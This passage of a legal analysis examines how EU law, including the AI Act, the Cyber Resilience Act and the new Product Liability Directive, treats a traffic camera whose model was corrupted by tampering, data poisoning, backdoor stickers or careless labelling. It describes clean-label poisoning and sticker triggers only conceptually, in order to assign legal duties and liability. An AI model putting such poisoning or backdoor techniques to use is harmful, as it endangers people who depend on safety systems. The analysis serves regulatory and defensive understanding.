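The recital's wording still fits case C if the contractor's staff took bribes. The staff had permission to open the files, but the person who bribed them was an unauthorised third party trying to change the camera's behaviour. If the staff were just in a hurry, nobody was trying to change it. An attacker could in theory learn which pedestrians the camera misses and exploit this, which would make an honest labelling error a vulnerability. But by that argument, almost any inaccuracy in a safety product would be a security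 flaw, and the preamble leaves safety risks unrelated to cybersecurity to other laws.

Authorities can also act against a product that complies with the Act but endangers people's health or safety, provided it also presents a significant cybersecurity risk. Because of that condition, this power would not solve the problem of carelessly labelled training data. The EU's general product safety rules fill some gaps, but they are for consumer products, so they would not cover the crossing camera, which a city buys.

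The contractor has no duties under the Act in any of the three cases, because it does not make, import or distribute the camera. The Act also does not compensate the injured woman, although a breach by the maker could help her prove a defect under EU product liability law.

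## The EU AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves careless labelling to other laws, most importantly the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). For high-risk AI systems, Article 10 regulates the quality of datasets and their labels, and Article 15 requires protection against data poisoning. Neither article applies yet, and in July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone both until at least December 2027.

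### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III to the Act, such as serving as a safety component in road traffic management, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside assessment under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The camera maker is a provider, and the city is a "deployer" with lighter duties.

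*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act to narrow its definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, and the preamble leaves it to the provider to determine what a system is for. However, a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, so a camera maker could not take its product out of the high-risk category by advertising it as a way to keep traffic flowing.

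Neither article would apply to the same pedestrian detector inside a car. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that only a few provisions apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which includes cars and aircraft. The EU intends to write matching requirements into the laws on those products. The amendments moved machinery into Section B, and the matching requirements for machinery are due by August 2028.

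### Article 10: errors in the data

Article 10 covers training data, validation data (for tuning the model during development) and testing data (for the final check). Providers must manage all three with practices "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system. These practices must address, among other things, the origin of the data, how the provider collected it, and preparation steps "such as annotation, labelling, cleaning". The datasets must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

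Article 10 is the clearest legal basis so far for dealing with case C. Marking a pedestrian as background is an error whether the annotator was careless or corrupt, so nobody has to prove a motive. Article 10 also covers the labelling instructions. Providers must examine their assumptions about what the data is supposed to represent, and "a pedestrian is a person on foot" is such an assumption. A dataset in which every wheelchair user counts as background would not be representative of the people on a crossing. Because the rules apply to testing data too, the maker could not defend itself by citing a good score on test images that the same contractor had mislabelled in the same way.

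How much the article demands depends on the phrase "to the best extent possible". The Commission's original 2021 proposal required data to be free of errors, without qualification. No large dataset could meet that requirement, given the label errors Northcutt and colleagues found even in widely used test sets. The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* still describes the requirement as simply "free of errors", though the summaries are marked as non-binding.

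A court would probably interpret "possible" by asking what a careful company in the same business would have done. Read literally, the word is stricter than "reasonable", since a provider could nearly always add another reviewer. But Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows for some remaining risk. A provider that relied only on its contractor's own assurance would struggle to defend itself. One that had another firm relabel a random sample, and corrected the errors this revealed, would have a good defence even if some errors survived. The Act gives no error rate or sample size, whereas the Chinese standards set some thresholds.

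Article 10 is less useful in case B. An altered image with a false caption contains an error, but in clean-label poisoning each image appears to match its label, so an inspector comparing the two would find nothing wrong. The article requires the maker to have practices that deal with the data's origin, but not to record each web address and download date.

The Act also lets a provider meet the quality criteria with a combination of datasets. This can improve representativeness, for example when a dataset with few night scenes is paired with one that has many. It is a poor remedy for poisoning, because adding clean data does little to reduce the effect of poisoned examples.

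### Records and suppliers

Annex IV lists the technical documentation that a provider must prepare before sale and keep for ten years. The documentation must cover where the training data came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and the procedures for labelling and cleaning it. Article 17 separately requires a quality management system with written procedures for data, including labelling. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can demand access to the datasets themselves. The Act does not expressly require providers to keep the datasets for that purpose, so an authority that requests them years later may find that only the documentation still exists.

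The labelling contractor has no direct duty under Article 10, but it may have one under Article 25. That article requires a provider and any company that supplies services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs to comply. Labelling plausibly counts as such a service, since the preamble mentions suppliers that help train models. Since the 2026 amendments, breaching this obligation can lead to a fine. The camera maker could use the agreement to require activity logs and the results of second reviews. But Article 25 only requires the parties to put what is needed in writing, so a contractor that then labels badly has broken its contract but not necessarily the Act.

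Free, open-source components are mostly exempt from this rule. A camera maker that downloads a free image model and fine-tunes it gets no right to ask how the model's developer collected the training data.

### Article 15(5): attacks on the data

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Under its fifth paragraph, they must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change what they do, or how well they do it, by "exploiting system vulnerabilities". The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. These include data poisoning and the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, which the paragraph calls model poisoning.

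Article 15 covers responding to data poisoning as well as preventing and detecting it. A provider with an excellent filter but no plan for removing poisoned images it discovers later has only dealt with prevention and detection. Responding normally means retraining without the affected images, so a provider could need the images' addresses and dates to comply with Article 15, even though Article 10 does not ask for them.

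The qualifiers in the two articles give providers different kinds of freedom.

| Wording | Where | What it could let the camera maker omit |
|---|---|---|
| "appropriate for the intended purpose" | Article 10 | Data checks that matter only for uses it has not advertised |
| "sufficiently representative" | Article 10 | Rare street scenes, if it can defend leaving them out |
| "to the best extent possible" | Article 10 | Corrections of errors that known methods would have missed |
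| "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | Article 15(5) | Strong defences against attacks it has assessed as unlikely |
| "where appropriate" | Article 15(5) | Measures against poisoning altogether, if it can justify this |

The last of these is the widest. A maker that took every image with its own cameras and labelled them in-house could reasonably decide that it needed no filter for poisoned web pages, but a maker that scraped the web could not. The second maker might still argue that few poisoning attacks are known, but risk also depends on how serious the harm would be, and a failure at a crossing can kill someone.

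### Does a poisoned web page qualify?

The attacker in case B is not clearly "unauthorised" under the first sentence of Article 15(5). The word could mean someone who gained access without permission, and if he owns the website, he is authorised to put any picture on it. The better reading is that he is unauthorised because he has no authority to alter the camera's performance. This fits the wording, which is about attempts to alter the system.

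The phrase "exploiting system vulnerabilities" is harder to apply to case B, because there may be no system yet when he publishes the pictures, only a company that collects images without checking them. That could be called a weakness in the company's process rather than in the camera. However, the third sentence of the paragraph largely settles this by listing data poisoning among the attacks that providers must deal with. Recital 76, on the independent site artificialintelligenceact.eu, also describes training datasets as assets that cyberattacks can use. Nearly all data poisoning happens before a system is finished, so excluding case B because the camera did not exist yet would exclude nearly all data poisoning.

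Like the Cyber Resilience Act's recital, the first sentence covers the bribery in case C because whoever paid the bribe is an unauthorised outsider. It less clearly covers an employee of the camera maker who corrupts labels out of spite and on his own initiative, because he is not a third party in the usual sense. A regulator could instead rely on the third sentence, which refers to attacks on the training dataset without specifying who carries them out.

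Article 15(5) cannot reach annotators who were merely in a hurry.

### Faults, attacks and undefined terms

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is the most detailed legal study of these provisions. It interprets paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15 as serving the same goal, consistent performance, but addressing different causes of failure. Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers unintentional errors and faults, while paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks.

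They call this split artificial because the EU's Cybersecurity Act defines cyber threats to include accidents as well. The conflict matters in practice because, under the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so one certificate has to serve two laws that define cybersecurity differently. The split is also hard to apply to labels, because an authority looking at a wrong label in case C would have to know why the annotator chose it before deciding which paragraph applied.

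The wording is stricter for accidents, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this may be because faults are mostly within the provider's control, while attackers are not. The distinction is fair for labels, since a provider can prevent much careless work by paying for time and review but has less control over someone determined to bribe labelers.

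Paragraph 4 also requires "technical and organisational measures", whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Many of the best defences against a corrupt annotator are organisational, such as having another firm check the labels. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether paragraph 5 implicitly requires organisational measures. This uncertainty matters less for data, because Article 10's "data governance and management practices" can include them.

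Another problem they identify is that the Act regulates systems, while most research on attacks concerns models. They argue that a provider should assess each component separately and then combine the results. On this approach, the maker of the crossing camera should examine the model even if a motion sensor would catch its mistakes, and examine the sensor even if the model scores well. Under Article 15, providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so the text firmly supports using the sensor. Redundancy helps in all three cases, although a sensor would not cure a breach of Article 10.

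The Act does not define "robustness", "lifecycle", "vulnerability" or "model flaws". Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when something other than an AI model did the same job. Suppose an AI camera ignores anyone wearing a certain sticker. If a simple rule-based detector replaced the model, the sticker would stop working, so the vulnerability is specific to AI. A default password on the camera is not specific to AI, because it would remain after the replacement. The test is easy to apply, but it only identifies where a weakness lies, not how much protection the law requires.

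Their study interprets the text, and they acknowledge having no evidence of how companies comply. Article 15 has not changed since they wrote the study.

### General-purpose models: describing the data

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Large language models are the main example. These rules are mostly about documentation. They have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

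The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to prepare technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Under Annex XI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the documentation must cover the type and provenance of the data, how the provider obtained it, curation methods such as cleaning and filtering, and, "where applicable", measures to detect unsuitable data sources. Companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to a shorter version, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

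Article 53 does not require a provider to check its training data for poisoning. A provider that filtered almost nothing could comply by documenting that accurately. The documentation would still help after an attack, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could request it and see which sources the provider had used. But the description of the data's "type and provenance" can be broad, and it need not identify the individual pages where somebody planted a comment.

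Providers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. In the Commission's template, providers list the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top tenth. A newspaper can use this list to find out whether a provider used its articles, but a poisoner's obscure website would probably fall below the cut-off.

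Models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Their providers must still publish the public summary of training data, as the European Commission notes in its explanation of the template. For a small company building on such a model, the summary may be the only information about the training data that the law requires the provider to disclose.

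This chapter would do little for the crossing camera even if its maker bought a ready-made model. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose mainly if it took a large amount of computing to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only recognises objects in pictures would usually not qualify.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

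The article does not mention poisoning. Recital 115 lists dangers including leaks, theft, cyberattacks and attempts to get round safety measures, and it names datasets, weights and servers among the things to secure. Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" includes the attacks named in Article 15, so a provider would have to consider poisoned training data. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on a recital and a comparison with another article. Article 15 gives providers of high-risk systems, even far less powerful ones, an explicit duty to address data poisoning.

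They also found no robustness duty for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. If hurried annotators spoil the preference ratings for a leading language model, Article 55 applies only if the result is a systemic risk that the provider must assess anyway. Article 10 would not apply to the model either, because it covers high-risk systems. A company that builds a high-risk system on the model would be responsible for the quality of data it has never seen.

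### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission, appeared in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among its signatories, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity.

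The code's security commitment aims mainly to prevent unauthorised access to models, unauthorised release and theft. Its detailed measures concentrate on controlling access to the weights, encrypting them and monitoring the systems around them. The code mentions training data only briefly, in a list of measures against insiders, where signatories agree to check it for signs of tampering. Signatories may substitute other measures that meet the same objective.

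This line has no equivalent in California's SB 53. It would cover an employee who alters a dataset, much as in case A, but it is a poor fit for an outsider who posts comments on public websites. The code also doesn't specify what a check should involve or how good it must be.

An exemption in the code confirms that its security commitment is aimed at theft. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing such a model, but not for poisoning, since a poisoned model is just as dangerous to its users whether or not a better one is free.

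### The 2026 deferral

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU approved a delay on 29 June. Its press release, republished in *Artificial Intelligence* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the change provides greater legal certainty. The amending law gives more specific reasons: the standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time.

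| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, including the crossing camera | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
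| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The law firm White & Case stresses in its alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the deferral applies only to the chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 10 and 15 are both in that chapter.

A system already on sale when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A maker that sells even one camera in November 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting either article. Providers of cameras intended for cities must still comply by August 2030, because cities are public authorities, but a private operator could go on buying the old design indefinitely.

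The exemption could also discourage repairs. Suppose the maker of an older camera learns in 2028 that the images used to train its model were poisoned. Retraining the model might count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply to the camera, including its documentation requirements. The maker could argue that the design is unchanged because the retrained model does the same job with cleaner data. Until the Commission or a court clarifies this, a cautious lawyer might advise changing as little as possible.

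### Who checks, and what a breach costs

Before selling the camera, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor, according to the amending law's preamble. The camera maker would assess its own system, so the same company would choose the filters, decide that they were appropriate and sign the declaration.

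The first outside check may therefore come after an accident. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act defines serious incidents to include a malfunction that directly or indirectly causes serious harm to a person's health. The woman's injury qualifies in all three cases, even without evidence of an attack. This is an advantage over the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duty would not cover hurried labelling.

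The authority could then examine the datasets. It could also order the maker to correct or withdraw the camera, which would probably hurt a small company more than a fine would. The compliance catalogue myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the ceiling for breaches of Article 15 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized ones face whichever is lower, and the amendments extended this concession to somewhat bigger firms. For a camera maker with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is:

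0.03 × €20 million = €600,000

The same company could in theory be fined €15 million under the Cyber Resilience Act for failing to meet the essential requirements. It would therefore have good reason to care more about that law than about the AI Act, although only the AI Act mentions its labels. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, but not Article 10.

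The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Before that date, ComplexDiscovery noted that the deferral would not delay the AI Office's full enforcement role. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

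The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The Office can inspect premises and order a company to retain data and documents. A data retention order could be especially useful after suspected poisoning. National authorities remain responsible for the crossing camera because the amendments leave critical infrastructure, including road traffic, to them.

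### The missing standards

Words such as "appropriate" are normal in EU product law because lawmakers expect technical standards to supply the detail. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on the AI Act by 30 April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The draft prEN 18284 covers dataset quality and governance, and the draft prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity. In mid-2026 White & Case said many of the standards and guidelines were still in development. ETSI's EN 304 223 is finished, but the EU would have to cite it for the AI Act before it could supply that detail.

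*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the Act concerns technical risk. It broke the articles on high-risk systems into 87 requirements, which four raters sorted into AI-specific risks, management processes and documentation. Only a minority directly addressed an AI risk. The raters were engineers and AI researchers, so lawyers might have sorted some requirements differently. Still, the result resembles the pattern in the American and British guidance, which is most precise about records.

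The dataset standard could change this for labels by specifying a sample size, a second reviewer from outside the project, and a way to test the labelling instructions before work begins. These are ordinary quality-control methods, and an inspector could verify each one. The cybersecurity standard will be harder to write, because no one can yet devise a test that proves a dataset is clean.

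## EU product liability for a poisoned model

Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act go to the state, so the woman injured at the crossing would receive nothing from them. Her main route to compensation from the camera's maker is product liability, which the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) overhauls for the first time since 1985. This new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every reasonable care. It doesn't mention training data, but it can apply to a camera that fails because of bad training data, since liability depends on how safe the product is.

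The new rules cover products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start date a day later, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that the EU has corrected it. Cameras sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers long disputed whether those rules treated software as a product. EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, so two identical cameras at the same crossing could fall under different rules.

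A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken initial steps and five with no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. At least four states have therefore finished, and others may have done so during the autumn.

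In a country that misses the deadline, the woman could not rely on the directive itself against a private company. The court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and she might be able to claim her losses from the state.

### Who pays, and for what

The directive defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software. The software can run on a device or in the cloud, so the directive covers a chatbot that people use in a browser, although the Cyber Resilience Act does not. The preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A company that sells another firm's product under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand.

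The camera maker is clearly a manufacturer. If it is based outside the EU, the woman can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If the maker built the camera on another company's model, that company may also be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, and she could then claim the full amount from either company. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so a camera maker that builds on such a model from a hobbyist is solely liable.

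The directive compensates only people, not companies, but they need not have bought the product. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

The woman could recover her medical bills, lost income and the value of a broken phone. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The 1985 rules excluded the first €500 of property damage and let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability. The new directive drops both limits (Wagner, 2025, *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*).

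Corrupted data appears in the directive only as a kind of harm. If a defective app wipes someone's family photographs, the app's maker has to pay for the loss. The camera maker in case A cannot claim under the directive for the training images the intruder altered, because it is a company and uses them for business.

### The claim step by step

The woman has to prove that the camera was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove why it was defective. This matters a great deal because a model's mistakes are hard to trace to particular images. Her claim is the same whether an intruder altered the images, the maker scraped poisoned ones, or a contractor's staff labelled them badly.

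The pedestrian's hospital records would prove the damage. To prove the causal link, she could use the crossing's video and signal log to show that the lights turned green for drivers while she was plainly visible on the road. A driver facing a red light would probably have stopped. If she stepped out against her own signal, the court could reduce her compensation to reflect her share of the fault.

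An insurer that has paid the injured pedestrian's hospital bills can take over her claim where national law allows it. Insurers can afford expert witnesses and may see several accidents involving the same camera, so they are more likely than she is to discover that a model has a systematic fault.

The defect is the hard part of the claim.

### When a model's mistake is a defect

A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. In assessing what safety a person is entitled to expect, a court must consider all the circumstances and apply the standard of the public at large, not of any particular person.

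No detector is perfect, so one missed pedestrian does not automatically make a camera defective. The maker could argue that its product misses fewer people than the best competing one. But under the directive, courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed at that purpose, and the example in the preamble is a smoke alarm. A camera that holds the lights at red while anyone is on the crossing comes close to this description. The maker might reply that the camera's main purpose is to keep traffic flowing, but the public would still expect it to detect pedestrians.

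In case C, a court should readily find a defect if the camera routinely misses wheelchair users because the labelling instructions left them out. Wheelchair users are an ordinary part of the public at a crossing. A warning in the manual that the camera "may not detect all pedestrians" would not prevent that finding, because under the preamble warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe.

A camera that fails to detect only people who wear an attacker's sticker is harder to classify as defective, since it works for almost everyone. Still, people are entitled to expect that a sticker on a coat won't stop the traffic lights from detecting them. Under the preamble, a product can also be defective "on account of its cybersecurity vulnerability", for example if it breaches safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. The directive does not define "vulnerability", so a court could apply the word to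 learned behaviour as well as to code.

Courts must take into account any ability of a product to keep learning once it is on the market. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. These provisions fit a camera that trains itself on footage from its own street, where someone could feed it misleading scenes. Most cameras, however, have weights that never change after they leave the factory, and most poisoning attacks target this design. A claim over one of those cameras has to rely on the general safety test instead.

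**Continuing control.** A court normally judges a product's safety as of the day it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, the court judges it as of the day that control ends. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can send software updates, even if it never sends one, so most connected cameras would stay under their manufacturer's control for years. A camera sold in 2027 might therefore have to meet the safety expectations of 2031, when the public may expect manufacturers to scan their AI models with tools that do not exist today.

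This could discourage makers from releasing improved models, so the directive provides that a product is not defective merely because a better version or an update came out later. If the maker retrains the model after the accident, the woman cannot treat the new version alone as proof that the old one was defective.

A finding that one camera is defective can help people injured by other cameras. According to the preamble, courts dealing with products that carry an especially high risk, such as life-sustaining medical devices, should be able to find a unit defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. A lawyer could argue that a device controlling traffic lights carries a similar risk. Cameras that run identical weights share any flaw in those weights more exactly than most physical goods share a defect.

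### Is a dataset a component?

If a dataset counts as a component, the woman could sue its supplier. This would matter most if the camera maker had gone bankrupt, because states may set up compensation schemes for such victims but do not have to.

The definition of a component does not exclude data as such. It covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible", as well as raw materials and certain digital services, provided that they are integrated into or connected with the product. Germany's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), likewise includes every non-physical object. The woman's lawyer could argue that training images are the raw material of a model, and could also cite the preamble, which lists the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system among the services that count as components.

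However, the preamble states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach to the 1985 directive in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), holding that a column's inaccurate and harmful advice about a herbal remedy did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. A folder of mislabeled street photographs looks much like a publication with wrong content.

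The exclusion of information does not quite settle the question, because a component need not be a product in its own right. Digital services can be components, although the directive does not otherwise apply to services. The requirement that a component be integrated into the product is a bigger obstacle. Navigation data reaches the driver's device, which uses it there, and steel remains in the finished car. The training images, however, stay on the maker's servers, and the camera contains only the weights they helped to shape.

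On the better reading, then, a dataset used only for training is not a component of the finished camera. A pretrained model is different because its weights end up inside the product, usually after some adjustment. A live feed of labelled images to a camera that keeps learning would also have a good chance of qualifying as a component. This distinction is odd policy, since a company that sells a poisoned model may owe the woman compensation, while one that sells the poisoned images used to train it probably does not.

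The labelling firm is less likely to be liable than the seller of a dataset, because it mostly provides a service. Even if a court treated its labels as a component, the firm could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the camera maker's instructions. For example, it would have that defence if it was told to tag only people on foot and did so.

The woman could still sue the firm under national tort law, but she would usually have to prove that it was careless and that its labels led to her injury. She would then face the difficulty of tracing the model's behaviour to its data, which she avoids by suing the maker. In practice, the maker would pay her and then try to recover the money from the firm, so their contract would determine who finally bears the cost.

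Wagner sees the reform as matching liability to control over risk, which supports this outcome because the maker of control software decides how a product behaves. The camera maker chose the data, wrote the instructions and decided whether to check the work. But a maker that uses a scraped dataset or a purchased model has much less control than this principle assumes.

### Evidence and missing records

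The woman has no access to the maker's files, but once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The video and signal log would probably be enough, especially if an expert had tested another unit and found that it missed similar people. She could then ask for the labelling instructions, the results of any second review, the miss rates for different kinds of pedestrian, and the record of where the images came from.

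The court has to keep disclosure necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document. It can also require the maker to present the material in an understandable form. The preamble also covers documents that the maker has to create by compiling what it holds, so the maker can't satisfy the court by handing over a mass of unlabelled files. This is a large change for some countries. Reed Smith reports that Belgium's government acknowledges that the new duty goes beyond its current rules on producing documents.

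The directive also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link. The maker can rebut each presumption with evidence of its own.

| What the woman shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | The camera was defective |
| The camera breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The camera was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The camera was defective |
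| The camera was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption suits AI best. The preamble names machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove, though she must still show that a defect is likely. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that is less demanding for claimants than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter national rules.

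A poisoned model's failure is less certain to count as an obvious malfunction. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, which nobody could dispute is defective. Lights that turn green in front of a visible pedestrian look just as bad on video, but the maker could answer that every detector makes some errors and that this was one of them.

There will be few safety requirements on which to base the presumption until December 2027, when the relevant parts of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act begin to apply. Before then, the woman would have to rely on other rules, such as national standards for traffic signals where these are binding.

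The disclosure duty covers only evidence at the maker's disposal, so a maker that has no provenance record withholds nothing when a claimant asks for one. This creates a perverse incentive because, on this point alone, a maker that keeps no records is better off than one that keeps incriminating ones.

Other parts of the directive weaken that incentive. If neither side can trace the images, the woman can more easily persuade the court that proof is excessively difficult, and she then has to show only that a defect is likely. The maker also loses its best rebuttal, because it cannot show that the data came from reliable sources or that it ran the checks it describes.

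A missing record could eventually count as a breach in itself. The preamble gives a product without legally required logging as an example of one that breaches safety requirements. But that example concerns logs of a product's operation, and a court might not extend it to the AI Act's documentation of training data.

| The provenance record | Likely effect on her claim |
|---|---|
| Shows images from a compromised website | Direct evidence that the model was unsafe |
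| Exists, but the maker refuses to produce it | The court presumes a defect |
| Shows careful sourcing and checks | Helps the maker rebut a presumption, but does not excuse a proven defect |
| Never existed | No presumption for that reason alone, but the maker has less to defend itself with |

### The defences

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence fails in cases A, B and C, because the model had learned to miss pedestrians before the manufacturer sold the camera. It would also help little with later defects, because the manufacturer remains liable for those that come from software within its control, including updates, and for a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. If an update made the camera ignore cyclists, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that the original version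 worked.

Under the defence relevant to poisoning, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer itself knew. Wagner counts the 1985 version of this defence among the features that make a supposedly strict liability regime resemble negligence.

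The maker of a backdoored model has a serious argument that it meets the defence's condition. A backdoor with an unknown trigger can escape every available test, and the maker would argue that the condition is met if the best laboratory in the world could not have found the defect. It could add that the defence would be meaningless if general awareness that poisoning happens were enough to defeat it.

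The woman's lawyers would answer that the danger was well known, even if nobody could find it in this camera. Researchers had put trigger stickers on images by 2017. On this view, the defence protects makers from liability for hazards that science has not yet recognised, and a maker that sells a product with a recognised hazard takes the risk that some units have it.

Courts disagreed in the same way over infected blood under the 1985 directive. In 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood containing HIV that the available screening could not detect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court rejected it for hepatitis C, because doctors knew that some blood carried the infection even though they couldn't tell which bags. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled similarly in a 1995 case about an exploding mineral water bottle.

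The English and German approach fits the purpose of strict liability better. If an unavoidable risk is known, the maker can insure against it and include the cost in the price, whereas the pedestrian can do neither. But the directive's test is whether "the defectiveness could be discovered", so the maker's reading remains possible until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it.

Even on the maker's reading, the defence would fail where an ordinary check would have exposed the bad data, such as comparing hashes in case A or relabelling a sample in case C. The maker would have to prove that no such check could have revealed the defect, which is difficult without records of the data. Its best chance would be in case B, if the attacker hid faint patterns in correctly labelled pictures. The woman could also argue that the defect was the camera's complete reliance on a model that might have a backdoor,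 which made it unsafe. The maker could have discovered that defect, because the lack of a motion sensor or other fail-safe was never hidden.

Timing could weaken the defence further, because the directive refers to what was known when the product went on the market "or" while it remained under the maker's control. Under the German bill, the relevant time is when that control ended. The maker still controls a camera that can receive updates, so if researchers published a working scanner in 2029, the maker could hardly claim after an accident in 2030 that the backdoor was undiscoverable.

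States may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies this. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. The same undetectable backdoor could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

The woman must also sue within three years of when she learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the camera went on the market, unless she has already started proceedings. The ten-year limit extends to 25 years for injuries whose symptoms emerge slowly, but not for defects that stay hidden, so a victim has no claim under the directive if someone first uses a backdoor in the eleventh year. A new ten-year period begins if the maker substantially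 modifies the camera, which might include retraining its model.

### The attacker's share of the blame

Someone other than the maker caused the poisoning in cases A and B, and perhaps in case C. Under the directive, a court cannot reduce the maker's liability to the woman on the ground that a third party's act contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The same rule applies if a driver contributed by not watching the road.

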